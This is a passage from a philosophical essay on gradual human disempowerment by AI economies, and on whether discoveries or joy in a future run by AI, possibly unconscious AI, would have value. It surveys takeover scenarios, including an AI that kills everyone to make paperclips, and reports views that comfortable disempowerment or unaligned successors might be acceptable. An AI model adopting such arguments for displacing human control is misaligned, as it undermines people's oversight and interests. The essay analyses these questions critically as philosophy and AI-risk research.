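But this kind of competition favours growth only while it lasts. A world government, or a firm agreement among the AI systems, could end it by dividing up the resources. Duvenaud expects coordination to become easier, but worries that people will have lost their influence before then. The winners' growth might still be worth something, depending on what the AI systems valued and whether they could enjoy anything.

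He also thinks the early decades might be pleasant. Goods and services would be cheap, and people could live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. He doubts that this comfortable disempowerment would last.

### Could people keep the income and the power?

The most direct objection is that people would own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would stop earning wages, but those with capital would still receive income from it, and AI could invest it for them as skilfully as for anyone else. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever remained at more than 50%. Rich human customers would also still influence the kind of culture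 AI systems produced.

On this view, the real danger is that a few people end up owning almost everything. The notes raise the question of how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the main AI companies, could lose their power if they had truthful AI to warn them. If they kept that power, most people would be powerless, but humanity as a whole would not count as disempowered.

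Cowen is more optimistic still. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he predicts "checks and balances forever", with many AI systems and plenty of human owners. He sees no reason to think AI systems in China and America would collude against people. This is a fair point against some takeover stories, but it doesn't affect Duvenaud's argument, because rival firms can each replace their staff without colluding, and their rivalry drives them to do it.

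Another defence is political. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

Duvenaud replies that owning things protects people less than they expect. English aristocrats held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and many of them knew the new entrepreneurs, yet most of the wealth it created went to others. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He also noted in August 2025 that ordinary investors could not directly buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, because both companies were private.

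The kings are a doubtful example. English monarchs noticed they were losing power, since Parliament's side executed Charles I and its allies drove out James II. The aristocrats fit better, because they stayed comfortable while their share of the country's wealth and influence fell. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people eventually lose even a small income.

Ownership could therefore keep people from becoming poor, but it wouldn't necessarily keep them in control. A shareholder who can't follow what a company does may approve whatever its machines propose. Property rights also need a state to enforce them, and automation would make the state need its citizens less. Voting has a similar problem. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Duvenaud also argues that governments tend not to put their most important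 decisions to a popular vote, and no country held a referendum before building nuclear weapons.

### What happens when the human share shrinks

People could stay rich for a surprisingly long time while losing almost all of their economic weight. In this invented example, people receive all of the world's income at the start. Output then grows 30% a year, far faster than any large economy has managed for long, while the human share of it shrinks 20% a year. Each year's human income is the previous year's multiplied by

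1.30 × 0.80 = 1.04

so it grows 4% a year. If the share shrinks 30% a year instead, the multiplier is 1.30 × 0.70 = 0.91, and human income falls 9% a year.

| | Share shrinks 20% a year | Share shrinks 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in human income | +4% | −9% |
| Human share after 30 years | about 0.12% | about 0.002% |
| Human income after 30 years, compared with the start | about 3.2 times as high | about 6% as high |

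In this scenario, human incomes would rise if humans' share of the economy shrank by less than about 23% a year, and fall if it shrank faster. Kulveit and colleagues call the first outcome relative disempowerment and the second absolute disempowerment. People might not be alarmed by relative disempowerment, because their incomes would be rising faster than in most rich countries today. But after 30 years, a boycott by every human on Earth would affect about an eight-hundredth of the economy.

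Even the first column may be too optimistic, because some things don't become cheaper as output grows. If the price of land kept pace with total output, it would rise 30% a year, and the amount of land that human income could buy would shrink 20% a year. Duvenaud expects the serious trouble to begin when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. People who already owned their homes would be safer unless property taxes rose with land values. Duvenaud imagines a society that comes to regard a family on an acre of land as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of digital minds.

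Wiblin objected that Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so the machines would give up almost nothing by leaving it to humans. Duvenaud answered by comparing humans to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government that liked monkeys could protect the forest. Without one, each newcomer who settled at the edge would have a reason to clear a little more of it, however much empty land there was elsewhere.

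### How much research AI already does

Thirty years of very fast growth would need continual new technology. If AI could not develop it, the machines' owners would still need human scientists, who could then bargain. So the evidence on whether AI can do research bears on both who would keep power and whether discovery would continue.

The largest body of evidence comes from mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking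 by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can pay to use. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had already presented ten results, and mentioned that an AI-generated disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture had inspired further work. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances too.

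It is uncertain how many of the October results will prove correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. But according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

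A correct proof can also be less original than it looks, or of little use to anyone else. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten earlier results drew on recent ideas by other mathematicians without properly citing them. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI has published 722 mathematical papers* (2026), a Russian-language report, relays the mathematician Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who looked up the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it if a journal had sent it to him.

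Even on a pessimistic reading, machines now do a part of research that until recently only people did. But people at OpenAI chose to run the project and decided which results to publish. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machines, because a computer can check a proof in Lean, while a new drug has to be tested in patients over time. The manuscripts are good evidence that mathematical discovery could continue without human mathematicians, but weaker evidence about the rest of science.

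Science could also go through a bad period before machines can carry it on alone. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. If young people also stopped training for research, human science could shrink during this period.

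### Would the machines keep going?

An AI system able to do research would also need a reason to do it, and almost any goal would provide one. A system that wanted to keep people healthy would study medicine, and one that wanted as many paperclips as possible would study metallurgy. Dung argues that control and resources help with nearly any aim, and the same is true of knowledge. Rivalry would be a further reason, since a firm or state that gave up research would fall behind the others.

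There are exceptions. A system with a modest goal might reach it and stop. A system that had defeated its rivals might suppress research, because a new invention could help somebody overthrow it.

Machines that pursued knowledge only for its uses would also choose their subjects differently. They would probably study batteries and neglect the Etruscan language. Pure mathematics would be a harder choice, since nobody can be sure in advance what will prove useful. Number theory had few practical applications for centuries, but it now protects online payments. Far-sighted machines might therefore support a good deal of apparently useless research, but only as long as the likely benefits justified the resources.

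Science and growth might eventually stop. A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has developed nearly all the technology that is physically possible. Further discoveries could then hardly improve its engines or its medicine. Progress might stop even earlier if each further improvement took more resources than it was worth. Faster research brings the stopping point nearer. If AI does a century of human science every decade, it does a thousand years' worth in a hundred years.

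Deutsch would object that knowledge can grow forever. He may be right about explanations, and mathematicians will never run out of theorems, but useful things to learn could still run out. Human scientists who reached technological maturity might keep doing research out of curiosity. Unconscious machines would continue only if their designers, or the competition that shaped them, had given them an aim that more knowledge could always serve.

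## Does new knowledge have value if nobody understands or enjoys it?

Suppose a civilisation of unconscious machines did have such an aim and kept doing research. One machine works out why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter, which physicists today can't explain. It stores the answer and starts on the next problem. The answer leads to no useful device, and no conscious being ever reads it.

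Someone who values knowledge only for its uses, or only for the pleasure of finding things out, should say that nothing good has happened. Many philosophers hold that knowledge has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, but this doesn't commit them to welcoming the machine's discovery. Knowing why there is more matter than antimatter could be valuable for its own sake, like an afternoon with a friend, and still require somebody to have it.

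### Two universes with equal pleasure

The best-known argument that knowledge is valuable for its own sake comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he imagines two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, distributed in the same way. People in one understand its nature and laws far better than people in the other understand theirs. Ross thinks nobody can doubt that the first universe is better. Since the extra value can't come from virtue or pleasure, he concludes that it comes from the knowledge.

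According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross counts virtue, knowledge, justice and pleasure as good in themselves. He ranks knowledge below virtue but above pleasure, although he says knowledge as a bare condition of the intellect is no better than pleasure.

In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka defends perfectionism, the view that some things are objectively good for people, among them knowledge, achievement and close relationships, and that acting rightly means promoting them as far as possible. In lectures at the University of Oxford (2024), he said that knowledge and achievement make a life better apart from any pleasure they cause or any desire for them. So a biologist who finally understood how cells repair their DNA would have a better life for it, even if the work made her miserable and she wished she had chosen another career.

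The philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone in *How both human history, and the history of ethics* (1984), a famous passage at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Utilitarians can agree because extinction would prevent so much future happiness. Parfit adds that people who care little about the sum of happiness could agree too, if they care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, because extinction would prevent what would probably be the highest achievements in these areas. He describes this position more than he defends it.

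Hedonists, who believe that pleasure is the only final good, have a reply to Ross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in response to his similar argument about virtue, and it works just as well for knowledge. A universe whose people understood more would normally contain more pleasure, since they could cure more diseases and build safer bridges. Readers who try to imagine equal pleasure in both universes may not quite manage it, and may still prefer the one that would usually be happier. Ross can make the pleasure equal by stipulating that the more knowledgeable universe also has more disease, but the hedonist can answer that its people would be more likely to defeat the disease eventually.

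Long-run effects are easier to set aside in smaller cases. A dying astronomer asks whether the faint signal she detected came from a planet. It didn't, but she would be happier believing it did. Many people would still think she was missing something if she died with that false belief. A hedonist can attribute this reaction to a useful habit of honesty, but that explanation seems less convincing when her mistake is nobody's fault and nobody else will ever learn of it.

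None of this shows that discoveries by unconscious machines would have value. Ross's universes both contain people, and one is better because its people understand more. He regards knowledge as a state of mind, and he says that anyone who imagines a universe without minds will find nothing in it to call good in itself. A machine that solves problems might have a mind in some minimal sense, but Ross describes knowing as directly apprehending a fact with complete certainty, which seems to require consciousness. Hurka says that knowledge makes a life better, so someone has to be living that life. Parfit's version leaves a little more room for value without consciousness, because a great scientific theory might be an achievement even with nobody left to admire it, but he is describing what humanity would fail to achieve.

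### Would a survey of every grain of sand be worth anything?

If knowledge is good in itself, perhaps every piece of it is. Philosophers often test this idea with the number of grains of sand on a beach. Someone who counted them would learn a new truth, but few people would think the world noticeably better for it. In another of his Oxford lectures, Hurka says that knowledge of a fundamental scientific law is well worth having in itself, but knowledge of how many blades of grass are in a lawn is not. Ross likewise thinks that general principles are worth more than isolated facts, and that a principle is worth more if it can explain more.

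It makes a great difference whether trivial truths are worth nothing or only very little. A bucket with a million grains of sand contains this many pairs of grains:

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

The two grains in each pair are some distance apart. If knowing one such distance had a billionth of the value of knowing Darwin's theory of natural selection, knowing all the distances in the bucket would be worth about 500 times as much as knowing the theory. Machines would be very good at this kind of work and could fill whole planets with the results. Someone who defends the value of knowledge can avoid welcoming that by saying that trivial truths have no value, or that no number of them adds up to the value of one deep truth.

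Nick Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, questions measuring truth by counting sentences, which he compares to measuring whisky by the number of swigs people take from the bottle. It is better to know that a man has a daughter and a son than to know only that he has a daughter, but only because the longer statement contains more truth. A sentence about how stars form may also contain far more truth than one about two grains of sand.

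The bucket example supports his view. Three coordinates for each of the million grains would determine the distance between every pair, so the survey contains either three million truths or 500 billion, depending on whether it records coordinates or distances.

But Ross faces the same difficulty, because it is hard to say that one principle explains more facts than another without a way to count facts. Counting isn't always necessary. Newton's theory of gravity explains nearly everything that Kepler's laws of planetary motion do, and the tides as well, so it explains more. But gravity and natural selection can't be ranked this way, because they explain different facts.

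Duncan Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, holds that truth can be a fundamental value even if some truths are more valuable than others. Chase Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, argues that if truth were intrinsically good, it would be the worst of all intrinsic goods, and that the best explanation for this is that it isn't intrinsically good at all.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that people's interests determine which truths are significant. In *Unacceptable Images*, the first chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he describes how American physicists failed to get public money for the superconducting supercollider, a huge machine for finding an elusive particle. Defenders of pure science say that a clearer picture of matter would have been worth having for its own sake. Kitcher agrees with them that science discovers truths about a world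 that doesn't depend on us, but he argues that the aim of science is to find significant truths, not just any truths.

Kitcher compares scientists' choices to those of mapmakers, according to the Carnegie Council's review of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. A hiker's map and a sailor's map of the same coast can both be accurate while showing few of the same things. Kitcher also imagines a chemist who studies a molecule out of curiosity, unaware that scientists first noticed it through an effort to placate the public about conditions in mines. Even the search for the ultimate constituents of matter is significant, on his view, because people are interested in what things are made of. He no longer believes that the rest of science would follow from the answer.

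Kitcher accepts that curiosity alone can make a truth significant, so his argument doesn't show that knowledge is valuable only for its uses. A collector may treasure a rare stamp for its own sake, even though it would be a scrap of paper if nobody cared about stamps. Knowledge could be valuable in the same way to curious people, or to curious AI successors if they were conscious.

The unconscious machines are harder to fit into this account. They have no curiosity in the ordinary sense, but they do have aims and spend more effort on some problems than on others. If any aim can make a truth significant, then a machine built to survey sand makes its own surveys significant. If only the concerns of conscious beings can do so, then nothing the machines discover is significant once those beings are gone. A defender of the account who wants to avoid both results has to judge significance by explanatory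 power, regardless of anyone's interests. That standard correctly treats the sand surveys as insignificant, but it doesn't clearly rank many of the machines' discoveries.

### Knowledge in a book that nobody opens

Karl Popper thought that knowledge could exist in a library even if nobody knew it. In his 1967 lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, he distinguished the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments, from both physical objects and conscious experiences, and he placed scientific knowledge among those contents.

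He supports this with two imagined disasters. In the first, people lose all their machines and tools and forget how to use them, but the libraries survive, along with people's ability to learn from books. Civilisation could recover after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and recovery takes thousands of years. The difference must lie in what the books contain, since people have forgotten the same things in both cases.

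Popper also imagines a computer that prints tables of logarithms that nobody ever reads. He says they still contain knowledge, because something counts as a book if somebody could understand it, even if nobody ever does. That somebody might be a visitor from space who arrives after humanity has died out. By this standard, the unconscious machines' archive would be full of knowledge.

Popper may well be right, and scientists talk this way when they say that a result is "in the literature". But his argument doesn't bear on whether unread knowledge is good. The surviving libraries have instrumental value because people will read them. He also counts false theories and bad arguments among the contents of thought, so being one of those contents can't by itself make something good. Even an accurate table of logarithms could be useless if nobody read it.

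Someone who thinks the unread archive is good also has to say what the discovery added. Its theorems were true before the machines proved them, so the value can't lie in their truth alone. It probably doesn't lie in the written record either, since a thousand copies of the archive would not be a thousand times as good. A more plausible answer is that the discovery created a new, correct representation of the world. But a thermometer on a lifeless planet represents the temperature correctly, and few people would think that makes the planet better. A defender could reply that theories are much richer than temperature readings, but would then need to explain why richness matters when nobody is aware of it.

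### A correct proof that nobody grasps

Philosophers of science disagree about what scientific progress is. Alexander Bird argues in *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007) that it is the accumulation of knowledge. He imagines a community that forms its beliefs by a worthless method, such as astrology, and happens to get them all right. One member then shows that the method is worthless, and the others give up their beliefs. If progress were simply a gain in true beliefs, this would be a step backwards. Bird thinks it isn't, because gaining those beliefs by luck was not progress.

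Finnur Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016), argues that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. One of his examples is Albert Einstein's 1905 explanation that tiny particles jiggle in water because molecules bump into them. The evidence for molecules was still too weak for anybody to know that he was right. Dellsén counts the explanation as progress straight away, whereas on Bird's account it would not count until there was better evidence.

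Suppose one of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released contains a correct proof that a computer has checked in full but no mathematician can follow. On Bird's account, mathematicians who rightly trust the check have learned that the theorem is true, so mathematics has progressed. On Dellsén's account, the proof itself isn't progress, because nobody understands why the theorem is true. The theorem might still help people understand other things. For example, if it showed how long a certain calculation takes, programmers could predict how their software would behave without following the proof.

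The machine might also file its proof away and tell nobody. In *Social Knowing* (2010), Bird considers a published discovery that everyone forgets until another scientist finds the paper years later and uses it. He thinks the discovery was part of scientific knowledge all along, because the journals kept it available to anyone who needed it. By the same reasoning, an unread machine proof could be part of scientific knowledge, as long as there is still a scientific community that could look it up.

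Dellsén argues in *Scientific Progress: By-whom or For-whom?* (2023) that progress depends on what science can do for those who receive its results, whoever produces them. On this view, if machines made every discovery under comfortable disempowerment, science would still progress for the people who learned from those discoveries. If no people were left, the only recipients would be other machines, and applying Dellsén's account would require deciding whether they could understand anything. Neither philosopher's account covers how much progress is worth, and on either one a science could advance while everyone involved in it was miserable.

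William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, says in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly about the subject.

His main example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring countries the same one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a controversial proof that relied on a massive computer calculation. Thurston thinks the controversy had little to do with doubts about the result. Mathematicians knew the theorem was true, but they also wanted to understand why. He compares this to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find they didn't really want them.

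Thurston had also seen new theorems reduce the number of people who understood a subject. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers were hard to read and assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it, though he thought plenty of interesting problems remained. By the time he wrote the essay, few people understood the subject as well as specialists had at its height. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes to about 1,200 people and tried to show them how he thought.

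An AI that solved the open problems in every field of mathematics at once could have the same effect on the whole subject. People who were comfortable but disempowered might then have access to far more proofs than any earlier generation, yet understand less mathematics.

Thurston was also defending his own way of working. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for never fully publishing the proof of a grand insight, though *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget this. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. This is a fair warning about how much written detail other mathematicians need, but it doesn't count against his claim that the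 details matter because they help somebody to understand.

Still, Thurston doesn't show that mathematics without humans would be worthless. He writes that theorems are "wasted if nobody else learns them", but he is talking about a human community. He also suggests, not altogether seriously, that mathematicians are the humans who advance human understanding of mathematics. That definition excludes machines, but it doesn't settle what their work is worth. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes his later statement that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding. Conscious machines that enjoyed explaining proofs to one another would have most of what he loved about the subject. Unconscious machines could exchange the same proofs, but it is doubtful whether they would understand them.

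### Nobody there to benefit

The classic argument that something can be good with nobody to experience it is about beauty. In *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) responds to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that nothing outside human existence can be good. Moore imagines two worlds that nobody ever sees. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is a heap of filth. He thinks it would be better for the beautiful world to exist than the filthy one.

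The same test applies to knowledge. Two imaginary planets contain only unconscious machines with equally large memories. The machines on one have worked out a complete and correct physics, while those on the other have stored random digits. No conscious being will ever visit either planet. Someone who agrees with Moore about the mountains might say the first planet is better because it contains a great theory.

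In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a society far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no conscious beings and nobody whose welfare matters. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". This comparison is partly circular. People build theme parks for visitors, so a park that can never have any is obviously pointless. A mountain range has no such purpose, and someone who thinks a great theory is more like the Alps than a theme park can agree with Bostrom about the empty park and still value the physics that such a society discovers.

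But Moore's example doesn't show that the beautiful world is good. It might be better than the heap of filth only because filth is bad. To rule this out, he would need to compare the beautiful world with one of plain grey rock. It is also hard to imagine an unseen sunset without imagining how it looks, which brings back the viewer that the example is supposed to leave out.

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, Moore says that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty. He also says that knowledge has little or no value by itself, although it is an essential part of the greatest goods. By the time he published *Ethics* (1912), he had come to think that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. He had therefore given up the view that something can be good without consciousness, which anyone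 who welcomes the unconscious machines would need to hold.

Someone can hold that view anyway. To call the future of unconscious machines good because of its discoveries, a person has to accept all of these premises:

1. Something can be good even if no conscious being ever experiences it, benefits from it or comes across it.
2. Correct theories and proofs stored in unconscious machines can be good in this way. It isn't enough that they count as knowledge in Popper's sense.
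3. Either every truth has some value, however trivial, or some truths are valuable for reasons that don't depend on what any conscious being cares about. Someone who chooses the first option must also see value in endless surveys of sand.
4. The value of the machines' discoveries outweighs anything bad about that future.

The first three premises show only that the machines' world would have something good in it, as a lifeless planet with one pretty crystal might. Adding the fourth still doesn't show that the machines' world would be better than human-led stagnation. To prefer it, someone would also have to believe that the machines' additional discoveries were worth more than everything people would otherwise have enjoyed, loved and understood. That is a strong claim to make about proofs that nobody will read, especially since people in the stagnant world would still learn about gravity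 and natural selection, often for the first time.

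## Would a civilisation run by AI contain anything good?

Someone who sees no value in proofs that nobody reads can still welcome a future run by AI, as long as somebody in it has a life worth living. If all moral patients count equally, an AI system's joy matters as much as a person's, and conscious successors could make the future as good as human-led progress would, or better. (Whether people may favour their own kind anyway is a separate question.) But the successors in the test future are assumed to enjoy their lives, whereas a real AI civilisation might contain nobody who enjoys anything.

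The blogger Scott Alexander tells two stories about a civilisation run by AI in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In the optimistic one, AI systems are a lot like people, but smarter. They live peacefully beside humans for a while, then leave to settle the galaxy, where they argue about politics, build monuments to great robots and make art that humans could understand no better than a caveman could understand James Joyce. In the pessimistic one, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, has no art or philosophy, and destroys all records of human history because they contain usable atoms. Alexander expects something in between, which could be catastrophic or basically fine depending on the details.

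### What a good successor would need

Consciousness matters most to Alexander, who thinks the future might be a total loss if it disappeared permanently. If any sufficiently capable information processing produces consciousness, then whatever outcompetes humanity will be conscious too. If only a few of the many useful ways to process information produce it, competition could eliminate it. The founders of effective accelerationism predicted that conscious minds would outcompete the rest, but Alexander sees no guarantee of that.

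There is little evidence about whether present AI systems are conscious. In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues set out a method for checking AI systems for features that leading theories link to consciousness, but the results depend on those theories being right. A large experiment on human subjects, published in *Nature* the same year, tested two of the best-known theories against each other and challenged both. Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in the internal activity of the company's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything odd. The best models correctly reported the planted concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that they can report on their internal states, though unreliably, but it doesn't show that having those states feels like anything. In early 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities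 combined many theories and indicators in one statistical model and concluded that the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. Models' own statements about whether they are conscious are weak evidence, because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing and companies train them in how to answer.

Alexander would also accept successors more readily if they were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a model like GPT already run at once, but he doubts that copies working together would be more like a nation than a hive. Competition might well favour the hive. Human firms spend heavily on contracts, managers and auditors because employees have their own interests, and copies with a single goal could save most of that expense. A hive would also be hard to assess for anyone who counts all moral patients equally, because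 a million copies having exactly the same happy thought might be a million good experiences or only one.

Alexander also hopes for art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Science is the most likely to survive, since even the paperclip maker needs physics. Art is less likely to survive. If people make it largely to show off to one another, as he suggests they may, minds without much individuality might never start. He thinks music in particular may be an accidental by-product of how the human brain is built. A system optimised only for one goal could lose art, philosophy, curiosity and any science that didn't serve the goal.

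Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI, so that human interests carry over. Alexander thinks this won't happen by default, and he cites chess as evidence. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. Merging with a person might likewise give an AI an advantage for a while and then become a handicap.

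### Why joy might not last

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more pessimistic than Alexander. In *Value is Fragile*, which he published in January 2009, he says he would be delighted by a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share. He just doesn't think humanity would get one by letting go of the steering wheel. He expects something dull instead. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Nate Soares published in 2025, applies the idea to the way companies now build AI. The combined argument goes roughly like this:

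1. In the long run, a feature of minds survives mainly if those in control want it for its own sake. Otherwise it has to be the most efficient way to get something else they want.
2. Consciousness and joy are probably not the most efficient way to get anything else.
3. They will therefore probably survive only if those in control want them for their own sake.
4. Few possible goals include them, and there is no known reason why training should produce one of those few.
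5. So a future controlled by AI will probably contain little consciousness and less joy.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise with the example of Deep Blue. It chose moves by estimating its chance of winning, and it wouldn't have played better if it had felt pleasure and pain. Pleasure and pain motivate humans because evolution started with crude signals to repeat or avoid an action, and added deliberation later. Engineers who understand what a piece of thinking does can usually find another way to do it. In the 2000s, many enthusiasts wrongly insisted that the only realistic route to AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron.

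This is some evidence, but chess is a narrow task, and a program that plays it well without feelings doesn't show that a mind could run a civilisation without them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are guessing and that some very deep kind of thinking might naturally be conscious, but they doubt that an AI would need much of it. Most of the computing in a galaxy devoted to making tiny titanium cubes would presumably be routine.

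The fourth premise concerns gradient descent, the method by which developers gradually adjust the numbers inside a model to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no law that makes the resulting model caring or fond of happiness. A system that started out conscious might even edit out its consciousness if being conscious didn't serve its goals. Though reluctant to make up odds, they put the chance that a superintelligence will care about consciousness at "significantly less" than 50%, and the chance that it will care about happy experiences lower still, but neither at zero.

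Yudkowsky thinks an AI that wanted most of what people want could still ruin the future by missing one thing. In one of his examples, a mind has nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third cares about real discoveries but not about experience, which would result in the world of unconscious machines discussed earlier.

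Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not get bored, because human boredom is a peculiar product of evolution. A different kind of mind would look for new things only as long as doing so helped it achieve its goals. A diner who cared only about flavour and had 10,000 meals ahead of her might try 200 restaurants and eat the other 9,800 meals at the best one. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips also would not reject that goal as worthless and rewrite it, because it would judge the change by how many paperclips resulted.

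How fragile value is depends on what has value. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. They think this would probably be a tragedy compared with what could have been. A strict hedonist who counted all moral patients equally would have to call it close to perfect. By the hedonist's standard, an AI only has to aim for a lot of happy experience, even if it doesn't share the human dislike of repetition or care whether discoveries are real. That goal is easier to get right, but on Yudkowsky's argument most AI systems would still not have it.

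### Good successors that nobody aligned

Some people who worry about AI still think an AI with its own goals could be a worthy successor to humanity. In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a deliberately implausible way to build one. Programmers simulate the Earth until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Nobody has trained these beings to do what humans want, so they are unaligned in Christiano's sense. But their history would be much like ours, and he finds the golden rule compelling here, because if humans turned out to be the ones in the simulation, they would want to be given control.

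He wouldn't welcome every AI in this way. He thinks people who expect to be happy with whatever AI does are picturing children who grow up and make their own odd kind of art. He suggests they might just as well picture an "automated PepsiCo" that spreads through the universe maximising profit or some garbled version of it. Such a future might be valuable, but it isn't obvious that it would be. He also separates whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it would be a good successor, since something can deserve kindness, as a dog does, without being fit to take humanity's place.

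Even if people knew how to build a successor that would probably be good, Christiano would rather they first built AI that did what they wanted. They could still hand over control later, after more thought, but they might not be able to undo a handover.

Matthew Barnett, who called comfortable disempowerment acceptable in the dispute over Dung's paper, is more sympathetic to the AI that companies are likely to build. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, from April 2024, he argues that someone who wants as much well-being as possible, regardless of whose it is, has no clear reason to prefer AI that shares human preferences. A man may feel real satisfaction when he gets the luxury wristwatch he has always wanted, and a conscious AI might feel the same about paperclips. On this view, the satisfaction matters morally even if the goal is silly.

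Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sophisticated minds. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it can't be very rare. He adds that most theories explain consciousness by the way a system handles information, and machines could handle it the same way. The octopus argument is weaker than it looks, because octopuses and humans are both products of natural selection. Natural selection may repeatedly produce consciousness as a way of guiding an animal, while engineers solve the same problem without it.

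Barnett also expects even unaligned AI to have preferences that resemble human ones, because developers train their systems largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. Yudkowsky's fourth premise is about the range of possible goals, most of which are strange, but developers don't pick from that range at random. Barnett's argument is a good objection to the premise as Yudkowsky first put it in 2009, when nobody trained AI this way. It is less effective against Yudkowsky's claim that missing one value can be enough, because preferences can be similar to ours and still leave out a value.

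Barnett also doesn't think human control would add much to the total amount of happiness, because few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. Apart from having children, he observes, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, for example as food. He expects that if people had obedient AI, they would spend nearly everything on themselves and their families.

### By-products and deliberate goods

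Barnett's wristwatch also suggests an objection to Yudkowsky's first premise. Something can be plentiful even if nobody wants it. A comment on *On the fragility of values* gives the example of carbon dioxide, which the modern economy produces in enormous quantities without anyone aiming to. Joy might be a similar by-product of an AI economy.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, answers Barnett in the comments below *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He thinks most of the value in the far future will come from beings who deliberately try to create good lives, because a computer designed for that purpose could produce far more value than one that happened to produce some while doing other work. As an illustration, suppose that 99% of a civilisation's computers do ordinary work and yield one unit of well-being each as a by-product, while the remaining 1% run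 the best lives anybody can design and yield 1,000 units each. For every hundred computers, the totals are

99 × 1 = 99 and 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

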